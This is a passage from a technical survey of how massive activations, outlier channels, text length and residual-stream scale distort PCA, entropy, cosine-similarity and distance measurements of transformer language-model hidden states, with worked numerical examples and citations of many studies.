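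For a spike at one token in 100, that is 1%, and the top share stays at about 0.993. An outlier dimension with a constant offset is the opposite case. If one channel sits at 50 for each of 100 tokens, it adds 250,000 to the total squared size, several times what the rest of the text contributes. Here $f=1$, so centring removes all of it. (If the channel also fluctuates from token to token, the fluctuation remains.)

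Measurements on centred data agree with this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. This share still depends on text length after centring. In Pythia-160M, it was 88% with text cut into pieces of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 tokens and 33% with 2,049. Treating the bound as exact and inferring the spike's size from the shortest pieces gives predictions of 64% and 30% for the longer ones. Most of the drop from 88% to 33% therefore comes from the larger number of ordinary tokens per spike in the matrix.

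### One hidden state per prompt, or an average

Many studies keep only the last token of each prompt, so the rows of $X$ are prompts. The last token is almost never at position 0, so the largest spike is excluded, but smaller spikes can remain. For example, if LLaMA2-7B is given single-sentence prompts, half ending in a full stop and half in a question mark, the full stops are spikes with a squared length of about 870,000. Since $f$ is one half, they contribute about 218,000 to the variance, while everything else contributes at most about 650. The first principal component would then separate the prompts by punctuation. Ending every prompt in the same way prevents this, because $f$ is then 0 or 1.

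Without spikes, the number of directions depends heavily on the prompts. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, kept one hidden state per prompt in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts that call for a one-token answer, the part of the variation closest to the model's prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, whatever the model's width. Guda attributes that number partly to how much the prompts require a model to distinguish, so it is comparable between models only if they all receive the same prompts.

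Averaging all tokens of a text shrinks a spike but does not remove it. The spike in LLaMA2-7B has a length of about 3,040, so it adds a vector of length 61 to the average of a 50-token text and 6 to that of a 500-token text. An ordinary hidden state has a length of about 25. Centring removes this offset if all texts are equally long, because every average then contains the same one. When lengths vary, the leading principal component may mostly reflect text length. Several spikes in one text make this worse because they point the same way and add up.

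### The drop in the middle layers

Skean and colleagues (2025) described a "compression valley", in which the entropy of the hidden states falls sharply in a model's middle layers and recovers towards the output. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured entropy layer by layer on 7,500 mathematical word problems in six models, from Pythia-410M to LLaMA3-8B, and on a single problem in three models of 70 to 120 billion parameters. In most of the six smaller models, the length of the first token's hidden state grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers, and entropy fell below 0.5 bits at the same point. Across models, the layer-to-layer changes in length and entropy had a correlation of −0.9 ± 0.18.

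The theorem leads us to expect a strong correlation, so finding one adds little evidence. The exceptions are more informative. In LLaMA3-8B, the first hidden state has a very large norm at nearly every layer, which leaves few changes to correlate. In Gemma-7B, all hidden states start with large norms, and the valley appears because the other tokens' norms shrink. The drop depends on the ratio $M/R$, which can rise either because $M$ grows or because $R$ shrinks.

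For more direct evidence, the researchers deleted what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in LLaMA3-8B and let the rest of the model run. The first token's hidden state then stayed at most about twice as long as the others, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, the spike builds up in more than one layer, and the valley disappeared only when they deleted every layer's contribution to the spike.

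The meaning of "decompressed" here depends on the unit of entropy. The paper's text gives these entropies in bits, but its plots label them "normalized". An entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to an effective rank of 1.4, which is still almost a single direction. A normalized entropy of 0.5, or half of the maximum, would correspond to an effective rank of 10 for a 100-token text.

A gentler test leaves the model alone and drops rows from the matrix. Delisle and Tan recomputed the first principal component's share of the variance without position 0, on texts of up to 128 tokens:

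| Model | All tokens | Without position 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, almost all of the apparent concentration of variance comes from one token per text, the first. Excluding that token barely reduces the concentration in Pythia and Qwen, and it no longer helps in Llama when the text is run without the BOS marker. The same exclusion therefore affects models differently. For example, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B look alike until the first token is excluded, and then look like opposites.

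Selecting tokens by the length of their hidden states works where selecting them by position fails. When Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of hidden states in Qwen3-8B that were more than five times as long as the median, the first principal component's share of the variance fell from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7 and from 99.1% to 2.5% at layer 18.

The choice of where to read the hidden state has a similar effect. In Pythia-160M, the first principal component held 64% of the variance after the last layer but 6% after the final normalization layer, which rescales every token. In three untrained copies, its share stayed between about 4% and 5% at every depth, so the concentration comes from training.

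### Explained variance and PCA plots

"Explained variance" is the usual score for how well a simpler description reproduces a model's hidden states. If the first principal component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction splits into

$$u_{\text{total}}=w_1u_1+(1-w_1)\,u_{\text{rest}},$$

where $u_1$ is the unexplained fraction along that component and $u_{\text{rest}}$ the unexplained fraction in all other directions. A large constant value is easy to reproduce, so $u_1$ is close to 0 and the total is roughly $(1-w_1)\,u_{\text{rest}}$.

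Delisle and Tan tested this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large learned set. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance while missing 33% of the variance outside the first component. In Gemma-2-2B, where $w_1$ is only about 0.78, a reconstruction that missed the same share would score about 93%. Explained variance can also fall while reconstruction outside the first component improves. For a published Pythia-160M autoencoder, explained variance fell from 97.6% to 88.1% as the texts grew from 128 to 2,049 tokens, although the error outside the first component shrank from 19.4% to 17.8%.

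Counting the directions above a threshold has the same problem. *CAST* (2025), a spectral analysis of GPT-2's layers, counts singular values this way. The count was about 763 in the first two layers at any threshold, but depended strongly on the threshold in the middle layers.

A low participation ratio can also affect other comparisons. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) scored how predictable the internal units of several training runs were. Runs that converged had participation ratios of about 98 to 107 over their first five layers. The runs it excluded had ratios of 30 to 46, and two of them fell to 2.2 and 1.1 at one layer. Every excluded run scored as more predictable than every converged one, because a nearly constant representation leaves less to predict. A participation ratio near 1 can thus come from either a poorly trained model or a single token with a large norm in a well-trained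 one.

The distortion is visible in a two-dimensional PCA plot. If a plot 10 centimetres across included the LLaMA2-7B spike, the ordinary tokens would form a blob about 2 millimetres wide. Two unrelated models can both produce this pattern of one distant dot and one blob. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, found this problem in GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, where the hidden state at position 0 had a far larger norm than the rest. They left that token out and scaled the others to unit norm before looking for structure.

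### An artefact, or a stage of processing?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute the valley to how the model processes information, not to measurement error. They propose that a model mixes information between tokens in roughly the first 20% of its layers, compresses it until about 85% of the way through, and then refines it for the next prediction. As evidence, they cite linear probes, which did best between 25% and 75% of the depth, where entropy is low.

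The entropy of $X$ is a poor guide to what the ordinary tokens contain. Lengthening one row lowers the entropy of the matrix without changing any other row, so entropy can fall without any loss of information about the text. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that models worked normally when a fixed average replaced their massive activations. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also disputes the link to quality. It found that representations near the low point still depended heavily on the particular words used, and that meanings separated cleanly only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise.

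*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) gives the best evidence for a real compression stage. Across 14 models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, the effective rank of centred hidden states fell to a minimum inside the network and rose again in 99.97% of cases. Keeping only the leading quarter of the token directions at the minimum reduced accuracy on answer labels by about 7 percentage points, so the model does use the information at that point. To check that tokens with large norms weren't responsible, Eliasof divided each centred hidden state by its norm, and 91% of cases still had an interior minimum.

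That check is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, an interior minimum means only that the lowest of the five sampled depths was neither the first nor the last, which would happen 60% of the time if the order were random. Second, the mean was subtracted before each row was divided by its length. With LLaMA2-7B's numbers and a 100-token prompt, subtracting the mean adds a reversed copy of the spike, with length 30, to every ordinary token, whose own content has a length of about 25. After the division, about 59% of each ordinary token's squared length still lies along the spike's direction, so the spike would still dominate even though all rows have the same length.

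In *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), the standard model's entropy fell to nearly zero in the middle layers, while a model with narrower middle layers kept a higher entropy. The paper interprets the higher entropy as less collapse, but smaller extreme activations would produce the same curve.

Removing the spikes' rows before any centring is a cleaner test, and the results so far are mixed. A correction to *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025), which studies models trained on protein sequences instead of text, reports that leaving out the long boundary tokens raised the effective dimension but preserved its rise and fall across layers. In Delisle and Tan's figures for Qwen3-8B, however, variance is not especially concentrated in the middle layers once the long tokens are removed. The first component holds 2.9% of the variance at layer 7,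 2.5% at layer 18 and 7.9% at layer 30. The spike is a real part of the computation, since attention heads use it as a sink. But it is also the main reason the valley is so deep, and ordinary tokens may go through a milder compression in some models and not in others.

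## When do cosine similarity and distance measure only a few channels?

When one channel is far larger than the others, the cosine similarity or distance between two hidden states may depend almost entirely on that channel. Leaving out the first token of a text removes most massive activations in some models, but the remaining hidden states are still not safe to compare, because outlier dimensions are large at ordinary tokens too.

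### Anisotropy is not the top singular share

If hidden states pointed equally in all directions, two random ones would have a cosine similarity near 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found higher values in almost every layer of GPT-2 and of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. In GPT-2's last layer, almost any two words had a cosine similarity close to 1. This tendency to point the same way is called anisotropy, and the mean cosine similarity of random token pairs measures it.

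*The Shape of Learning* (2023) also uses "anisotropy" for the top singular share of the centred data matrix, which can be high even when the mean cosine similarity is low. In a 100-token text, the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B push the top singular share above 0.99. But the first token belongs to only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so it can change the mean cosine similarity only slightly. The concentration that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace to massive activations is therefore compatible with low anisotropy as measured by mean cosine similarity.

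A channel can also raise the mean cosine similarity without adding to the top singular share of the centred data. For example, if a channel is exactly 50 for every token, centring removes it. But if the rest of each hidden state has a squared length of 650 and no preferred direction, that channel raises the mean cosine similarity of the uncentred states to about 2,500/3,150, or 0.79.

### How much each channel contributes

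The hidden states (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. Without the first channel they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the similarity is 0. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves more generally that the cosine similarity of two vectors approaches 1 as the value they share in one channel grows, whatever the values in the other channels.

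Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this effect by splitting cosine similarity into one term per channel:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}c_i(u,v),\qquad c_i(u,v)=\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The average of $c_i$ over random pairs is channel $i$'s contribution to anisotropy, the expected cosine similarity, and these contributions sum to the total. "All Bark and No Bite: Rogue Dimensions in Transformer Language Models Obscure Representational Quality" reports them for 500,000 pairs of Wikipedia tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four models from the late 2010s with 768 channels each. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one channel contributed at least 99% of the anisotropy. Removing the five largest contributors left anisotropy at or below 0.25 in every layer of every model.

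This breakdown depends on the coordinates, since a rotation can spread one channel's contribution over hundreds. Trained models can also be anisotropic without a dominant channel. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) applied the same formula to sentence averages from two multilingual models. In the last layer of XLM-R, anisotropy was 0.99 and one channel contributed about 90% of it. In multilingual BERT, anisotropy was 0.61, but the largest channel contributed only about 5%.

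### Raising every score, or deciding the order

A large channel can affect cosine similarity through its mean or through its variance. Suppose a channel has the same value $c$ at every token, and the other channels always have a total squared length of $R$. If two hidden states have a cosine similarity of $s$ in those other channels, their full similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=w+(1-w)\,s,\qquad w=\frac{c^2}{c^2+R}.$$

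With $w=0.9$, pairs with $s=0$ and $s=0.5$ score 0.90 and 0.95. The pairs keep their order, but all scores are high and the gap between these two shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05.

Raw cosine scores are hard to compare between models because their averages differ. According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), the last hidden states of different prompts have an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, and about 0.8 in a Pythia model. A score of 0.5 would be high in the first two and low in the third. The average also depends on which of a model's vectors are compared. *Lost in State Space* (2026) studied Mamba, a design that replaces attention with a running summary of the text. For ten unrelated sentences, the final summaries had a mean similarity of 0.9999, while averages of the token outputs from the same model had a mean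 similarity of 0.453.

A channel with a mean near 0 and a very large variance contributes positively to the similarity of some pairs and negatively to that of others, so it adds little to anisotropy but determines which pairs score high. To detect this, Timkey and van Schijndel computed the similarity of every pair with and without the largest contributors and correlated the two sets of scores. The squared correlation, $r^2$, is 1 if the relative scores stay the same and near 0 if scores from the remaining channels barely predict the original ones.

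| Model and layer | Anisotropy | Share from the largest channel | $r^2$ without that channel | $r^2$ without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
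| Word2Vec (one fixed vector per word) | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 | 0.993 |

The largest channel in layer 11 of GPT-2 acts mostly as a constant. It contributes over a quarter of the similarity, but removing it barely changes the relative scores. In layer 11 of BERT, a single channel determines nearly all of the differences between pairs. The dominant channel in XLNet's last layer has both effects, because its mean is 180, while the other channels average close to 0, and its variance is also exceptionally high. These effects build up inside the network. For the input embeddings of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, the scores before and after removing one channel had an $r^2$ of 0.999.

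### The same problem in Euclidean distance

A channel that never changes has no effect on Euclidean distance, because subtraction cancels it. The distance between (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) is 1.41 with or without the first channel. If the second vector is (90, 0, 1) instead, the distance rises to 10.1 and the first channel accounts for 98% of the squared distance, although the cosine similarity is still 0.9999.

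For two hidden states $x$ and $y$ drawn independently from the same data,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2=2\sum_j \sigma_j^2,$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of channel $j$. A channel's share of the average squared distance is therefore exactly its share of the total variance.

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated their test with distances, removing the channels with the largest variance. In layer 9 of GPT-2, $r^2$ was 0.990 without one channel and 0.002 without three, probably because the three are large at the same tokens, so any one of them can preserve the pattern of distances when the others are removed. Testing channels one at a time would miss their combined effect.

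A single channel can also reorder a layer's cosine similarities without dominating its distances. In BERT's last layer, removing one channel gave an $r^2$ of 0.990 for distance but only 0.213 for cosine similarity. One possible reason is that the combined length of the other channels varies from token to token. The weight $w$ in the formula above then differs between pairs, so even a constant channel can change how the pairs rank.

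The imbalance appears smaller in some recent models. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 2,048 token representations per model and found that the largest channel held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17%. The top five channels together held about 19%. These shares can be far higher in samples that include massive activations.

### Is it safe to delete the dominant channels?

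Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether models need the channels that dominate similarity scores. They set each one to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing these channels had almost no effect. In BERT the channels mattered somewhat more, though still less than their share of the similarity would suggest. Many of them responded mainly to full stops or to position 0. Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that similarity scores mostly reflected a small part of what the models do.

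Other deletions did serious damage. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, zeroed outlier dimensions in every layer at once. Zeroing two of these dimensions raised RoBERTa's prediction loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while zeroing two random ones raised it only to 2.00. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, replicated the damage. BERT's accuracy on a test of logical relations between sentences fell from 84.5% to 58.4%.

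The number of layers changed explains only part of the disagreement. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) changed only the last layer of eight newer models, and the results varied widely. Next-word accuracy fell from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B, but only from 48.4% to 48.0% in Gemma-9B. Timkey and van Schijndel's result for GPT-2 and XLNet therefore does not hold for language models in general.

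If deleting a channel damages a model, that doesn't prove the channel carries information about the text. Macocco and colleagues found that in most of the models they studied, the outlier dimensions push almost constantly towards frequent words such as "the", and the remaining channels outweigh that push when another word fits better. A nearly constant value like this can be essential to the model but reveal little about how two inputs differ, as with the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B.

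Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, provide more direct evidence that high-variance channels can carry useful information. They fine-tuned eight small models on five binary classification tasks, then classified each input using only whether the value of the channel with the largest variance was above or below a threshold. In GPT-2, this rule averaged 79.7% accuracy, against 81.9% for the full model. It also came close to the full model on several tasks in ALBERT, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In BERT it averaged only 69.4%, against 83.6%, and it did similarly poorly in RoBERTa, DistilBERT and Pythia-70M.

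So deleting the largest channel from a fine-tuned GPT-2's data would discard a number that nearly determines the model's answer. But the model may not need that channel, since others can carry the same information. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling BERT's two outlier dimensions before fine-tuning lowered each of nine test scores by at most 3 points, compared with up to 44 points when they disabled them afterwards. BERT can evidently learn to use other channels. But BERT is one of the models in which a single channel was not sufficient, so this result is weak evidence about GPT-2.

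Deleting a channel is easiest to justify when it is nearly constant or tracks only punctuation and position. It is hardest to justify after fine-tuning, which can make the same channel the one that separates the answers. A researcher can check by testing whether the channel alone predicts the property of interest. Deleting the channel from recorded data does not affect the model, but it can remove the difference that the comparison was meant to find.

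### Rescaling channels, or comparing ranks

Z-scoring keeps every channel but gives each the same variance. It replaces the activation $x_j$ with $(x_j-m_j)/\sigma_j$, where $m_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. Unlike deletion, z-scoring can be reversed with the saved means and standard deviations. However, it gives a channel that carries the answer the same weight as each of the hundreds of others.

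Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosine scores with human similarity judgements for 4,577 word pairs, averaging each word's vector over at least 200 sentences. Z-scoring brought the scores closer to the human judgements in every layer except BERT's early ones. Subtracting the mean without rescaling failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three channels still determined the similarity ranking. Earlier studies had concluded that the last layers lose much of the meaning of words. After z-scoring, those layers matched human judgements about as well as the middle ones, so the apparent loss came largely from using cosine similarity on the raw vectors.

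In some models, individual channels are only part of the problem. Hämmerl and colleagues used XLM-R to find the English translation of a sentence among 1,000 candidates. Zeroing 18 large channels raised average accuracy from 50% to 60%, and whitening, which also removes correlations between channels, raised it to 70%.

Another option is to measure similarity with Spearman correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank within the hidden state, so a largest value of 100 counts the same as a largest value of 3. For (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1), Spearman correlation is 0.5, while cosine similarity is 0.9999. With $d$ channels, a channel that ranks first in both hidden states adds only about $3/d$ to the score, which is 0.004 for 768 channels.

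Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested when a rank-based measure works better than cosine similarity, using 19 measures, 19 models and seven sets of labelled sentence pairs. In the nine models where one channel held more than 1% of the variance, the rank-based measure's Spearman correlation with the labels was on average 0.053 higher than cosine similarity's. In the other ten, even the best alternative to cosine similarity gained only 0.001. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one channel.

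The largest channel's share of the variance predicted the gain with a correlation of 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2. Anisotropy predicted it less well, at 0.69, which is consistent with the fact that a high mean can raise anisotropy even when the variance is low. The variance of each channel is therefore a more useful guide to choosing a measure than the average cosine similarity.

Parupudi also removed the ten leading principal directions. In the nine models with concentrated variance, the agreement between cosine similarity and the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the best alternative lost 87% of its advantage. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. In the other ten models, removing the leading directions made cosine similarity slightly worse, presumably because those directions carried useful information.

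### Averages depend on the length of the text

To compare whole texts, researchers often average the hidden states of all tokens into one vector. Averaging cancels much of what differs between tokens but none of what they share, so longer texts can look more alike whatever they say. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each hidden state as a shared vector $\mu$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ channels. For texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected similarity of the averages is roughly

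$$\mathbb{E}\cos(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/m)(1+\rho/n)}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}.$$

For single tokens this equals $1/(1+\rho)$, which is the anisotropy. Two unrelated texts of equal length would then score as follows:

| Anisotropy of single tokens | 10 tokens each | 100 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

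Mitra and Kumar write that the bias grows with anisotropy, but $\rho$ falls as anisotropy rises. At these lengths, their formula gives the largest change for the least anisotropic model. Real tokens from one text also share a topic, so their averages converge more slowly than the table suggests.

Mitra and Kumar tested the effect on 164 programming problems, each with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For four code models, they measured how much closer the other languages were to Python than to one another. The ratio of the shortest to the longest solution, in tokens, explained 52% to 75% of the variation in this score. In CodeLlama-7B, the standardized effect of the length ratio was +0.86 with averaged cosine similarity and −0.37 with CKA, which measures how similarly two sets of hidden states arrange the same items.

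A researcher could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same model and programs. The reversal does not prove that CKA gave the right answer, partly because Mitra and Kumar applied it only to tokens that occurred in both programs, while the averages used all tokens. Under their formula, shorter texts have a lower expected similarity, so Python's short programs should make it look more distant from other languages, contrary to the claim that they make it look close.

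The length effect was weaker for translated sentences in Mistral-7B, where the length ratio explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity for English-French pairs and 33% for English-German pairs. It explained less than 1% of the variation in CKA scores, but those scores averaged 0.9997, so there was almost no variation to explain.

Massive activations can reverse the length bias. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's effect on the average shrinks as the text grows, so two texts that share only the first token's massive activation would have averages with a cosine similarity of about 0.997 at 50 tokens and 0.97 at 500. Length can therefore move two models' scores in opposite directions if only one model has a massive activation at the first token.

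Subtracting the overall mean does not reliably solve the problem. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports the average similarity between random pairs of online comments in the model DeBERTa. It was 0.879 when both comments were under 15 words and 0.970 when both were over 120. With the mean subtracted and the comments cut to a fixed length, it was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each lay in their own region, away from the overall mean. Comparing only texts of similar length controls for length more directly, but this is harder with translations because the same sentence can take far more tokens in one language than in another.

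## What does the size of an activation mean when the model rescales it?

The overall length of a hidden state differs between layers, tokens and models, even when its dominant channels are excluded. Every raw variance and distance depends on this length, although normalization layers remove most of the difference before a block processes the hidden state.

### Why hidden states get longer with depth

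When a block adds its output $f$ to a hidden state $h$, the squared length becomes

$$\lVert h+f\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2+2\,h\cdot f+\lVert f\rVert^2 .$$

The last term is never negative, so the hidden state can shrink only if $f$ points against it strongly enough to outweigh that term. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that growth is more natural, because each block computes its output from the hidden state and the two often point partly the same way. Let $\rho$ be the length of $f$ divided by the length of $h$. The hidden state grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ if $f$ is perpendicular to it and by $1+\rho$ if both point in exactly the same direction. With $\rho=0.3$, it grows by about 4% in the first case and 30% in the second.

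If $\rho$ stays about the same from layer to layer, these factors compound into exponential growth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) reports an average factor of about 1.045 per layer in GPT-2 XL, or roughly 8 over its 48 layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that the mean length in LLaMA-3.2-1B rose much more, from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at what they call layer 31. The model has only 16 layers, so they may have counted attention blocks and MLPs separately. Even if the hidden states were equally spread out in direction at both points, their total variance would differ by a factor of about 10,000.

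Addition alone doesn't explain the exponential growth, although Liu and colleagues attribute it to addition. Normalization rescales the hidden state before the block reads it, so a block with given weights writes an output of the same size whether the hidden state has a length of 10 or 1,000. If 32 blocks each added a perpendicular vector of length 10 to a hidden state of length 10, the result would have a length of about 57, and each block would change the hidden state proportionally less than the one before. For exponential growth, later blocks have to write larger outputs, so their weights or gains must grow with depth. Training may favour this because normalization makes old content hard to cancel exactly but easy to outweigh with something slightly larger. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves an upper limit that grows exponentially with depth, at a rate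 that depends on weight decay. This limit allows exponential growth but doesn't show that it must happen.

The growth rate varies a lot between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured average factors per layer of 1.11 in GPT-2 small, 1.08 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.33 in Qwen3-8B-Base. Over the layers it analysed, total growth was 4.3, 1.5 and 4.4 respectively, so the same change in depth could multiply the raw variance by about 2 in Gemma and 19 in Qwen. Growth depends partly on the model's design. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes one remedy that multiplies the normalized input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell+1}$, and another that normalizes each block's output before adding it.

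### A scale that does not affect the output

Consider a model that normalizes before each block and once more before its output head, the final matrix that turns a hidden state into word scores. Multiply its embeddings by a positive constant $c$, along with the last matrix (and bias) of every attention block and MLP, so that everything written to the stream becomes $c$ times as large. The first hidden state is now $c\,h_0$. Let $m$ be the mean squared activation of a hidden state $h$. The normalization layer then returns

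$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(c\,h)=\gamma\odot\frac{c\,h}{\sqrt{c^2m+\varepsilon}}=\gamma\odot\frac{h}{\sqrt{m+\varepsilon/c^2}} .$$

Apart from $\varepsilon$, this is what the block received before, so it computes the same thing and writes $c$ times its old output:

$$h'_\ell=c\,h_{\ell-1}+c\,F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})=c\,h_\ell .$$

The same step applies at every layer, and the last normalization layer removes $c$ before the output head. LayerNorm also cancels a common factor, because it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) include this kind of rescaling among the changes they use to align separately trained models before merging their weights.

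In models that use one matrix for both the embeddings and the output head, rescaling the embeddings would also multiply the scores by $c$, but dividing the gains (and any offsets) of the last normalization layer by $c$ cancels this. If a block reads the stream without normalizing it first, dividing its input weights by $c$ cancels the factor there. The same rescaling is therefore possible in more than one design, although different weights have to change.

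The constant $\varepsilon$ rarely matters. For a hidden state with a root-mean-square activation of 0.2 ($m=0.04$) and a typical $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001, tripling the stream changes the normalized output by about 0.01%. If $c$ were 0.01, however, $\varepsilon/c^2$ would be 0.1, and the output would shrink to about 53% of its original size. Multiplying $\varepsilon$ by $c^2$ as well makes the two models exactly equivalent.

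Rescaling the stream by $c$ multiplies every raw variance by $c^2$ but leaves the model's answers the same, so a difference in raw variance between two models cannot by itself show that they compute anything different. Any threshold in raw units has the same problem. Dividing LLaMA2-7B's stream by 30 would reduce its largest activation from 2,622 to 87, below the limit of 100 that Sun and colleagues set for massive activations, although it would still be about 13,000 times the median.

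The stream can be rescaled freely only if all of it is multiplied by the same factor. Multiplying the output of one layer alone, or the hidden state of one token, changes the proportions in which later layers mix old and new content. If a block adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, it turns a hidden state of length 10 by 45 degrees, but one of length 100 by only 6 degrees. As *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* points out, a block that reads a normalized input has no information about the length of a particular token's hidden state, so it can match its output to that length only on average. The size of a block's output relative to the stream therefore gives information about the block's effect that the raw size doesn't.

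The size of the residual stream also matters in training. McClendon and colleagues call it "close to free in the forward direction and consequential in the backward one". A hidden state that is $c$ times as long receives a gradient $1/c$ times as large. Two models that differ only by this factor give the same answers, but they could give different ones after being fine-tuned with the same settings.

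### What survives a rotation

Rotating the stream of an RMSNorm model also leaves the output unchanged, as shown earlier, provided that the learned gains become part of the next weights. Let $u$ be the hidden state after RMSNorm has divided it by its root mean square, but before it applies the gains. The next matrix $W$ then computes

$$W(\gamma\odot u)=\bigl(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\bigr)\,u = A\,u ,$$

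so a new matrix $A$ can absorb the gains. *ARO* (2026) adds that the embeddings, all layers and the output head must share the same rotation $Q$. Rotating each layer differently would break the addition.

Together, the two freedoms turn the data matrix $X$ into $cXQ^{\top}$. All inner products between hidden states are entries of $XX^{\top}$, and

$$(cXQ^{\top})(cXQ^{\top})^{\top}=c^2\,XX^{\top}.$$

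A rotation therefore preserves all lengths, angles and PCA variances, and the scale factor changes only the units.

Rotating a model's activations changes the number of outlier channels. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread applied a fixed random rotation to a model's residual stream. Before the rotation, its activations were far from normally distributed, and afterwards their kurtosis was almost exactly 3, the value for a normal distribution. The spike in LLaMA2-7B, for example, has a length of about 3,040, which a random rotation would spread over 4,096 channels at a typical magnitude of about 48 each. No channel would stand out, so the token would have no massive activations by the usual definition, but its activation vector would still be more than 100 times as long as an ordinary token's.

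Theus and colleagues show that $Q$ can also be a tall rectangular matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1, which adds channels to a model without changing its function. Going from 768 to 1,536 channels this way would leave the total variance the same but halve the average variance per channel.

If the gains stay where they are, far fewer rotations work. Suppose two channels have gains of 2 and 1. After turning their axes by 45 degrees, the same operation becomes

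$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which mixes the two channels. A normalization layer can't do this, because it stores only one number per channel. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that when the gains distinguish every pair of channels, only reordering the channels and flipping their signs remain possible. In five public models, no two channels had the same gains in all the normalization layers, so the restriction applies to them.

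LayerNorm permits even fewer changes because it subtracts the mean over channels. If the second activation of (3, 4, 0, 0) changes sign, the mean falls from 1.75 to −0.25, and all four centred activations change in magnitude. Sweeney found that a LayerNorm model allows channels to be reordered, but allows signs to be flipped only in all channels at once. Permitted changes altered the word scores of seven models by at most 0.00013, whereas flipping individual signs in GPT-2 altered its scores by as much as 106. The model allows every rotation only after someone rewrites it in RMSNorm form and folds the gains into the next weights.

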